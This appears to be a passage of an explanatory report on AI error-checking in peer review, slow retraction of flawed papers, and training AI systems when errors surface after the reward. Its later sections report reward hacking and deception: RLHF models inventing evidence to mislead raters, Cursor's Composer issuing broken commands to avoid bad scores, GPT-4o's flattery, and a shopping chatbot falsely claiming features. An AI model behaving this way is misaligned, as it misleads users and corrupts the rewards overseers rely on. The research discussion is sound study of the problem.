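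The best-known test of error-finding is SPOT, a benchmark that Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* from 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had admitted. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of its complaints matched a known error, so somebody checking its output would have had to read about 16 complaints to find each known error. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

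Newer systems do much better. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's tool on the 29 SPOT errors that concerned proofs and equations in mathematics and computer science. Gemini found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single attempt. The tool, which runs the same model many times, found 26 (89.7%). It splits a paper into sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the findings into one report. In one paper, Gemini's single attempt missed a false claim that the tool refuted by constructing a counterexample.

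The 21% and 90% results, a year apart, aren't directly comparable. The 21% covered every kind of error, including duplicated images, and Son and colleagues were stricter about what counted as a match. On proofs and equations alone, o3 had already found 63% of errors when given four tries. The errors were also public by 2026, so a newer model's training data may have included the retractions. Jayaram and colleagues don't say how many false complaints came with the 26 successes. Even so, AI systems can now find a large share of serious mathematical errors, which they couldn't do reliably in early 2025.

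### Reading the code as well as the paper

AI reviewers have a clear advantage over most people because they open the code files that come with a paper. In Kim and colleagues' study, 74% of the papers came with code, and half of all the papers had at least 18 code files. The scientists praised the AI reviewers 28 times for inspecting the code. GPT-5.2 found that the central formula in a paper on simulating electrons in solids differed between the text and the algorithm, and it used the code to show why the difference mattered. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

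A paper describes only what its authors chose to describe. Code can show that test data leaked into the training data, and logs can show that the authors ran an experiment twenty times and reported only the best run. A venue that receives many AI-generated papers should ask for both. An AI arguer's owner can supply them with almost no effort because the system produces them anyway, and an AI checker can read more of them than any volunteer would, which also makes AI useful for replication. Authors could fabricate logs too, but the fake logs would have to agree with the code and the results.

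### Choosing what is worth doing

Editors also have to decide which sound work deserves space, and AI reviewers are weaker at this. The most common complaint in written comments on the AAAI pilot was that the AI reviews misjudged papers' novelty and importance.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research, all written by an AI model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. Another human researcher would choose the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time, according to the August 2026 estimate. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most other models did about as well as a coin toss.

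With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time. But several of the models near chance are among the best at other tasks, so being good at finding errors doesn't seem to give a model good research judgement. A venue short of space shouldn't let an AI reviewer choose between sound papers yet.

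### Authors who write for the machine

The best time to use an AI reviewer is often before a paper is submitted. Google offered its tool to authors at STOC and ICML in the weeks before their 2026 deadlines, and it reviewed over 4,700 submissions. Of the authors who answered a survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. The computer scientist Vijay Vazirani said it had found a "subtle though fatal bug" in his algorithm.

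Only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors found the feedback mostly or entirely factual. But the false alarms went to the authors, who were best able to dismiss them, and took up no reviewer's time. The survey had 857 responses, so most authors didn't report whether the feedback was factual. Jayaram and colleagues also concede that weak papers will look better once their obvious faults are gone, and that reviewers will have to work harder to recognise them.

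AI review is less helpful when authors learn what raises its scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the text of 60 conference papers, with no new experiments, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Wang and colleagues cite other controlled studies with similar results, but reasonably caution that a higher score for the same science may partly reflect clearer writing. Baumann and colleagues found that the changes to the 60 papers were mostly stylistic, but that some of the more substantial ones added interpretations the experiments didn't support.

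Human reviewers respond to presentation too, but an author can't test a paper on next month's referees fifty times, and a trick that works on one referee may fail on another. An AI reviewer that reads every submission gives all authors the same target, which they can practise on in private. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that tests carried out before authors have adapted will overestimate how reliable AI reviewers turn out to be. An AI debater that trains against an AI critic gets even more practice.

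Keeping the model and instructions secret would make practising harder, but it would also stop outsiders from checking the system. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish both, which a venue can do while keeping its test papers private.

### Whether conferences should wait

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews at all. They set two minimum conditions: AI reviewers must preserve the variety of expert opinion, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. They think current systems fail both.

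The researchers' evidence on the variety of AI reviews is mixed. Among 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, the fully AI-written ones resembled one another only slightly more than the rest did (0.486 against 0.467 on a measure of textual similarity). The gap was wider when the researchers generated new AI reviews of 60 papers. Claude's reviews of about 22% of these papers included some version of "how does the method handle", whereas the most common stock phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

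Their evidence on scores is stronger. In the generated reviews, GPT's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, while human reviewers' averaged 4.3. Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI-written reviews at ICLR predicted the final decisions. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so about 71% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because only a fifth of reviews were AI-written, so most papers would have had more human scores to average.

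Little of this counts against what AAAI did. Its AI reviews gave no scores, so there were none to inflate. Each paper had only one AI review, which hardly reduces the variety of a panel, according to Kim and colleagues' figures. Biswas and colleagues describe AI reviews as complementary to human ones. The two sides disagree mostly about how much testing should come first.

Baumann and colleagues are right on that point. Every paper in the AAAI pilot got an AI review, which left no comparison group, so the pilot can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions. If AAAI had given them to a random half of the papers, it could have compared the halves. Other conferences have set up randomised trials. For its 2025 conference, ICLR ran one in which an AI system commented on the reviewers' own reviews. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback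 in Their Reviews?* that the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews and that reviewers revised about a quarter of them. NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 that randomly assigns reviewers to work with no AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing what kind of help, if any, each reviewer had.

Waiting also has a downside, because a conference that provides no AI reviewer still gets AI reviews. The AI-text detector Pangram labelled 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-written. Such reviews come from tools that nobody has tested, and reviewers may not admit to using them. Baumann and colleagues accept that bans are hard to enforce and want conferences to offer well-tested tools. The evidence so far supports using AI to produce criticisms that a person then checks, but not letting AI scores decide anything.

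### How to trial an AI checker

Organisers should first work out how much time people can spend checking the AI's complaints, because this limits how many they can check. Kim and colleagues' scientists took about seven minutes per rating, counting a criticism twice if two of them rated it separately. At that pace, a venue that can spend half an hour per paper can check about four complaints. It should tell the system to list only its four most serious ones and should not count any success that depends on a longer list.

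This false-alarm budget matters most when organisers run the checker repeatedly. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs would produce about 100 issues and, on average, find the critical error once. Checking every issue at seven minutes each would take nearly 12 hours, as long as the two human reviews that the AI was supposed to make easier.

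False alarms also harm authors. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge research proposals. With ordinary instructions, an older open model called LLaMA-3.3-70B caught 5.4% of the weak proposals and passed all the sound ones. With stricter instructions it caught 55.6% of the weak ones but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. If it did equally well on 1,000 papers, 300 of them flawed, the results would be:

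| | Ordinary instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 16 | 167 |
| Sound papers flagged | 0 | 179 |
| Flags that are wrong | 0% | 52% |

Under the strict instructions, an editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject more sound papers than flawed ones. People should use flags like these only to decide where to look first.

Once they have a budget, the organisers need papers with known errors. They can ask experts to plant the kinds of error that have got past the venue before, and add some real ones from published corrections. The set should include untouched papers, to count false alarms, and reworded copies, to test whether wording alone changes the verdict. They should keep the set private, so that neither authors nor AI companies can train on it. If the checker catches 32 of 50 errors, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%.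 With 200 errors, the margin shrinks to about seven points either way.

The organisers should then run the checker about five times on each paper, to separate the errors it misses by chance from those it never finds. Dycke and Gurevych found that harmless edits alone changed much of what their AI reviewers wrote, so a single run is a poor guide to the next. If the errors the checker never finds have something in common, such as being in figures, human reviewers should concentrate on errors of that kind.

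Planted errors show only whether the checker finds mistakes that somebody thought of. To learn what else it misses, the organisers should give a random sample of the real submissions it passed to careful human reviewers who haven't seen its report. If those reviewers find no serious errors in 100 papers, the share of passed papers with serious errors could still be as high as 3%. For other papers, the organisers can show the AI report to a random half of the reviewers and log everyone's hours. This will show whether the report saves time, and whether people who have read it stop looking for errors on their own.

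They should repeat the trial whenever the model or its settings change, because a newer model isn't always a better reviewer. Kim and colleagues built an automated benchmark from the criticisms that their scientists had rated highly. GPT-5.2 raised 32% of the human reviewers' best points, while GPT-5.4 raised only 27%. When they let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, it raised 42%, and about 95% of its criticisms were still sound. It made about seven criticisms per paper, which would take about 50 minutes to check at seven minutes each.

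## Correcting errors after publication

Even a well-tested checker misses some errors, and correcting those depends on readers. A reader who notices a problem complains to the journal or posts a comment on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers. The editor asks the authors to respond, may ask their university to investigate, and then decides whether to correct or retract the paper. This can take a long time because the editor, the authors and the university are usually in no hurry.

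### From complaint to retraction

Science Chronicle (2025), a science news site, describes a study of retracted COVID-19 research. Even with worldwide attention on COVID-19, the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022), a digest from a site that tracks retractions, describes two nutrition papers that lasted more than three years after outsiders reported problems to the editors. A week later, Retraction Watch noted that a mathematician had withdrawn a preprint 24 years after posting it.

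The medians make correction look faster than it is, because they leave out papers that nobody has retracted yet. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,213 papers that PubPeer users had publicly reported for sharing images with other papers, a sign that the studies didn't happen as described. By March 2024 journals had retracted only 34.1% of them, although more than 90% had been in print for over three years. As with the security flaws that Anthropic reported, people found problems faster than anyone fixed them.

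A journal may decline to retract a paper even when an author asks it to. Retraction Watch reports that in 2026 a journal in the JAMA group turned down an author's request to retract a paper on oxycodone, because the journal saw no falsification.

A retraction also leaves the papers that cited the original unchanged. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a study from May 2025 that reported large benefits for students. Other researchers had cited it hundreds of times by the time the journal retracted it. Some of the citing papers may mention it only in passing, while others may rely on it for their conclusions. Somebody would have to read each paper to find out, and no one is responsible for doing so.

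AI systems can pass on retracted findings too. Researchers asked ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4o model, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. Newer models may do better, especially if they look up a paper's current status. But Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 230 sources, found little direct evidence about how published papers and their corrections affect later research and AI systems.

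### When errors grow faster than corrections

Richardson and colleagues also measured how fast fraud and its correction are growing. They collected 32,786 papers that experts suspect came from paper mills, businesses that sell mass-produced and often fabricated research. These are their doubling times, with the annual growth that each implies:

| | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill articles | 1.5 years | 59% |
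| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| All publications | 15 years | 5% |

To see what these rates do, suppose that paper mills publish 1,000 articles in the first year and journals retract 1,000.

| Years later | New paper-mill articles that year | Retractions that year | Retractions per 100 new paper-mill articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
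| 3 | 4,000 | 1,880 | 47 |
| 6 | 16,000 | 3,530 | 22 |

Over the seven years, paper mills would publish about 41,500 articles and journals would retract about 14,300. At least 27,000 paper-mill articles would remain unretracted, and the actual number would be higher because many retractions are of other kinds of paper. By the end, journals would be retracting more than three times as many papers a year as at the start, but the number of unretracted paper-mill articles would still be growing.

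A constant delay alone doesn't explain the widening gap. If journals retracted every paper-mill article three years after it appeared, each year's retractions would equal only a quarter of that year's new paper-mill articles, but both numbers would grow at the same rate. If retractions of paper-mill articles are growing as slowly as retractions in general, then journals are either catching a smaller share of these articles or taking longer to retract them.

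The trend can't continue for long. If paper-mill articles began at 1% of the literature, these rates would take them past 40% within nine years. Richardson and colleagues also warn that some of the growth may come from people looking harder for fraud that was always there, but experts think most paper-mill articles have escaped detection. The data end in early 2024, so they don't measure what AI arguers have done since, but they show that correction was already falling behind before anyone could generate a plausible paper for $15.

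Journals have sped up by retracting papers in groups. Most retraction notices now appear in batches of more than ten. Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* (0.25% of the total) who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. Investigating one such editor can cover dozens of papers.

The databases that index journals can drop a whole journal, which makes publishing there worth less to an author. Web of Science and Scopus, two of the largest, each drop about a hundred a year. Roughly ten times that number publish paper-mill articles. Paper mills and their brokers can also switch to other journals. A business called ARDA advertises journals in which it can guarantee publication. Scopus later dropped a third of the journals it indexed that were on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of journals in general. ARDA replaced them, and its list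 grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024.

### Whether AI speeds up replication

Checkers could catch up if AI made it much faster to test published results. How much AI could speed this up depends on the kind of test. A *reproduction* reruns the original code on the original data to check the published numbers. A *replication* needs different data, which somebody usually has to collect.

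In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which worked without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT in charge and little human oversight. Each team tried to reproduce results from leading social science journals, looked for coding errors and proposed further tests of whether the results were robust.

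| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction rate | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major coding errors found | Most | Fewer | Fewest |
| Time taken | Less than AI-led | Less than AI-led | Most |

In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), the AI-assisted teams found about 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led teams, but significantly fewer than the teams with no AI. Perhaps people search less carefully when they have an assistant to ask.

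That earlier version came out in 2025, so the AI systems in the experiment are now well out of date. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what AI can do. A team planning to use AI for reproductions today should run a new trial rather than rely on the 37%.

An AI system that reproduces only 37% of papers could still be useful if people interpret its results correctly. Suppose it tries 1,000 papers and reproduces 370, and human teams could reproduce 940 of the same papers. Then about 570 of the AI's 630 failures, or 90%, would be on papers that humans could reproduce. A failure would therefore be very weak evidence against a paper, but each success would save a human team from having to try.

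Reproduction catches only some errors, however fast it becomes. Rerunning an analysis on invented data, for example, will give the published numbers every time. Human teams in this experiment reproduced 94% of results, whereas only about half of the papers in the SCORE project held up on different data. The two projects used different papers, so the gap between these rates is only approximate, but a result can clearly be reproducible from its original data and still fail on different data.

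AI speeds up replication with new data much less than reproduction from existing data, because collecting the data takes most of the time. Suppose a replication takes 50 weeks to recruit participants and collect data, and four weeks to plan and analyse. If AI does the planning and analysis ten times faster, the total falls from 54 weeks to 50.4, or by 7%. AI cannot shorten the follow-up period in a study that tracks patients for five years. But a reproduction that needed only four weeks of planning and analysis would take two or three days. AI will therefore help most in fields where the evidence is already on a computer, such as economics and machine learning, and in mathematics, where checking a result only requires checking the argument.

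### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Some of the manuscripts concerned famous questions, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats this warning above its list of computer science papers.

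OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). In all, it changed or withdrew 17 manuscripts (2.4%) within three days.

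This was much faster than the 139-day median for COVID-19 journal articles. Mathematicians around the world were paying attention to the manuscripts and OpenAI's reputation was at stake, which gave it reasons to cooperate that a paper mill lacks. OpenAI was also both author and publisher, so it didn't need an editor's decision or a university's investigation. In August, after experts accused it of breaking academic norms in an earlier set of results, it had also promised to update that paper within the week, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

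Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants to protect mathematics from AI, complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Mathematicians advising OpenAI were friendlier, but they too called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). OpenAI decided how many manuscripts to post at once, and people outside the company were left with much of the reading.

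Three withdrawals reveal little about how many of the manuscripts are wrong, because that depends on how many people have read closely. About 45% came with code for a computer to check, which leaves roughly 397 that a person has to read. The three withdrawn manuscripts were among these, and they shared one mistake. The number of fatal mistakes to expect among the 397 depends on how many manuscripts readers had gone through when they found it:

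| Manuscripts read closely | Fatal mistakes found | Fatal mistakes to expect in all 397 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 397 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate also assumes that readers chose manuscripts at random, but they surely didn't. They probably started with the manuscripts on famous problems, which OpenAI had the most reason to check before publication. It may be years before anyone carefully reads a manuscript on a minor problem.

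We would learn much more from a random audit than from waiting for complaints. If specialists read a random 60 of the 397 manuscripts and found no fatal mistakes, the share of manuscripts with such mistakes could still be as high as 5%, or about 20 manuscripts. If each manuscript took 40 hours to read, which is a guess, the audit would take 2,400 hours, while reading all 397 would take nearly 16,000.

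### What a person still has to check in a computer-checked proof

The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had any such code. But Lean verifies the theorem as written in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version mistakenly written for all natural numbers is false and no proof of it can pass. The opposite mistake is worse, because it can produce a true statement much weaker than the paper's, and a proof of that will pass.

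The release includes Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript contains the model's claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary.

Comparing the two statements is usually easy for an expert, and far quicker than refereeing a proof, but it can become a large job. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's trusted library. Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Five weeks after OpenAI's release, nobody had systematically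 run these tests on its manuscripts, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

The program that checks the proofs can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of these bugs in 2026, when AI systems became good at finding them. Lean's developers then encouraged people to write independent checkers. There are now 36, including one by Breitner that is itself formally verified. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians rushed to run it through his checker. As with OpenAI's manuscripts, a famous result got many volunteers at once. But a computer check, unlike human reading, takes little more effort for an obscure theorem than for a famous one, so Lean helps most with the manuscripts that nobody wants to read.

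### When a late correction is good enough

A delay in correcting a claim is tolerable if people find out about the correction and either haven't yet relied on the claim or can undo the harm from relying on it.

An error that nobody has read usually meets the first condition. A wrong proof of an obscure theorem can sit on a server for ten years without hurting anyone. The exception is a claim that people or AI systems use without reading closely, such as the construction with the sign error, which went into two more manuscripts. Publishers can make early reliance less likely by labelling unchecked work clearly, as OpenAI did. At the other extreme, a paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality featured in a US Senate hearing before the BMJ Group retracted it, according to Retraction Watch.

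Whether people can undo the harm from a mistaken claim depends on how they used the claim. A mathematician can look for another proof and a school can drop a teaching method, but a surgeon can't always reverse an operation. An AI system that developers have already rewarded for an error is harder to correct than a paper.

Publishers can do most about the third condition. The notice needs to be on the preprint, on copies on other sites and in the databases that AI systems search, as well as on the journal's website. Someone should also write to the people known to have used the result.

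A rough calculation shows how the conditions interact. Suppose r people a day start relying on a false claim, the correction takes T days, a share i of those people can't undo what they did, and a share n of the rest learn of the correction. The number left with lasting harm is

r × T × (i + (1 − i) × (1 − n))

With ten people a day and the two COVID-19 retraction times, the formula gives:

| | Days to correction | Can't undo it | Others who learn of it | People with lasting harm |
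|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, few learn of it | 139 | 20% | 50% | 834 |
| Slow, most learn of it | 139 | 20% | 95% | 334 |
| Fast, few learn of it | 29 | 20% | 50% | 174 |
| Slow, most learn of it, mostly reversible | 139 | 2% | 95% | 96 |

The slow correction in the last row results in less harm than the fast one above it. So an institution that can't investigate faster can still prevent a lot of harm by telling people about corrections and asking them not to take irreversible steps based on one unchecked paper. But telling people later doesn't help if they can't undo the harm, so in those cases the institution needs to find the error before anyone acts on it.

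## Training an AI when errors are found after the reward

Developers usually update an AI arguer as soon as a judge has scored its argument, so even a month is a long time to wait for a correction.

### From one reward to three million

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this kind of training, called reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a question, the model writes several answers, and a judge scores them. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The changed model writes the next answers, and the cycle repeats.

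Each adjustment is called an update, and it usually draws on many answers at once. One training run that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers, per update.

A scientist can learn from a late retraction, but a late finding of error doesn't change a model unless its developers train on it. They also can't simply undo one bad reward, because it changed the model that produced every later argument. Removing its effect exactly would mean redoing all the training that followed.

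Suppose developers score 200 arguments per update and make 500 updates a day, and a reliable verdict on an argument takes 30 days. By the time the first verdict arrives, they will have made 15,000 updates and rewarded 200 × 500 × 30 = 3 million arguments. With 512 arguments per update, the total would be about 7.7 million.

A flaw can become much more common in that time. Suppose one argument in 1,000 uses a misleading trick that the judge likes, and each update raises the odds of the trick by 0.1%.

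| Day | Share of arguments that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 3% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 21 | 97% |
| 30 | 99.97% |

The growth rate is invented, but with any delay, the verdicts show only how common the trick was earlier. The verdicts that arrive on day 30 are for the 100,000 arguments from the first day, only about 130 of which used the trick. Developers who rely on verdicts alone won't learn until day 44 that the trick had spread to half of all arguments a month earlier.

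### Whether models learn to convince instead of being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The experiment studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an automatic scorer stands in for human raters. The paper distinguishes the correctness that developers want from what hurried people approve and from what the scorer rewards. Training raises the scorer's rewards, but it improves correctness only as far as the three agree.

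Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the answers and by 14 for the programs, but correctness barely changed. In one version of the experiment, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests.

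In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The scorer didn't see the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw any sign that the model was exploiting the scorer. However, they repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human ratings. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation.

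The correction makes the original result poor evidence about ordinary training, where a competent developer would let the scorer read the story. The experiment is closer to a case where a judge has to score an argument a month before anyone can check it. Even for that case the evidence is fragile, because with the newer model the exploitation disappeared while the stories were still cut short, although accuracy stayed near chance.

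### Waiting for the verdict

The obvious remedy is to withhold the reward until the answer has been checked. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts. At eight each evening, the system collected questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. A model made four attempts at each of 500 questions, searching the web and giving a probability each time. The system stored these attempts, looked up the outcomes the following evening and only then calculated the rewards and updated the model.

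The reward was −(p − z)², where p is the forecast and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scored −0.04 if the event happened and −0.64 if it didn't. The persuasiveness of an explanation did not affect the reward. Over eight days of training, three small models generally became more accurate, and their probabilities matched the outcomes more closely.

On average, 35.65% of the questions had no available answer when the system checked, and Han and colleagues discarded them. At 2,000 attempts a day, that wastes about 700 attempts. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

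A delay of 30 days would hamper training far more. Developers who wait for each batch of verdicts before making the next update can make about 12 updates a year. They could instead keep the model writing and update it whenever verdicts arrive, but each verdict would then be about an argument written by a much older version of the model.

Training on even slightly old output is risky. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every training method tested when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), a study of GRPO, a common training method, repeated runs with delayed data all collapsed at the same point. Developers usually limit the lag or adjust the calculation for it. In the invented example, the lag would be 15,000 updates at the original pace, though smaller and less frequent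 updates would change the model less in that time.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) is more encouraging, because it found that old answers still contain useful information. It traced the damage to penalties for answers that the current model would hardly ever give. But an error found late leads to this kind of penalty whenever the model now uses different arguments. If the model still makes the same mistake, the penalty is safer and more useful.

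### Paying now and correcting later

Developers can keep training at full speed if they reward arguments immediately and repair any damage when they discover it. The software company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, this way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for obvious regressions.

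Composer's developers found two flaws that their rewards had encouraged. Composer works partly by issuing commands, such as one to open a file. The developers had left invalid commands out of the training data, so Composer learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail a task and thus avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures and the second by changing the reward for edits.

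These repairs worked partly because the delay was short. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour, and the developers noticed the missing edits by monitoring how often it made edits. If reactions took 30 days, the company could release 144 versions before it learned anything about the first. Jackson and colleagues expect the delay to grow as models work unattended for longer, though users will then judge finished work, which should make their reactions more informative.

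After developers fix the reward, the model still takes time to unlearn a trick. In the invented example, suppose they correct the judge on day 30, and each update then lowers the odds of the trick by 0.1%. The trick would still appear in most arguments for another 16 days and would take a month to fall back to one argument in 1,000. Larger penalties would work faster but might also suppress good arguments that resemble the bad ones.

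### Going back to an earlier model

A developer who has saved earlier versions can return to one from before the flaw spread. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. An update had made several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

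The model had passed its tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

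This is better evidence than the story-reading experiment that real training can reward the wrong thing, because it happened in a product with 500 million weekly users. The error was also relatively easy to undo, because anyone can notice flattery within days and a good earlier version was available. A subtle mistake in a proof might take months to find, and by then the company would have built several newer models on the flawed one.

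Returning to an earlier version of the model also discards whatever else it has learned since. In the invented example, returning to day 0 would lose all 15,000 updates. If developers saved the model daily, they could test the saved versions for the trick and return to day 7, when it appeared in only 3% of arguments. They would then lose 23 days of training instead of 30. They would still need to correct the judge before retraining, or the trick would come back. If the retrained model found a different trick, they might not discover it for another month.

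### Predicting the verdict

A developer who can't wait for the verdict may be able to predict it from early signs. Recommendation services have a similar problem when they want to know what users will still value weeks later. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) compared three ways of choosing recommendations: waiting for the full outcome, using only what users had done by the second day, and predicting the outcome from everything seen so far. Prediction worked better than the other two and nearly as well as having the full outcome without delay.

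A later paper, *Impatient Bandits* (2025), gives a formula for how much early signs can help. Apart from a small rounding error, the bound on the expected loss from a poor choice is

e^(−V) × (the bound when waiting for full outcomes)

where V measures how much information the early signs add about the eventual outcome. If they add nothing, V is 0 and prediction gains nothing over waiting. At V = 0.7 the bound roughly halves, and at 2.3 it falls to a tenth.

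For arguments, the early signs might be a checker's first doubts or a failed attempt to rerun the code. But unlike a recommended product, an AI arguer in training changes in ways that raise its predicted score. If the predictor scores arguments higher when they have many references, training will produce arguments with more references. Developers can keep retraining the predictor on new verdicts, but those verdicts will always concern arguments from a month ago.

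In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a way to make the prediction harder to manipulate. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, who each had a requirement and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

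When shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but their true score fell below zero. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the products had it. Liang and colleagues then had a second model simulate what happened after each purchase, and the shoppers rated the advice after seeing the simulated outcome. Satisfaction and true scores rose together, and the chatbot told the shopper that none of the televisions had 8K. In a separate study with real people, this training improved both their choices and their satisfaction.

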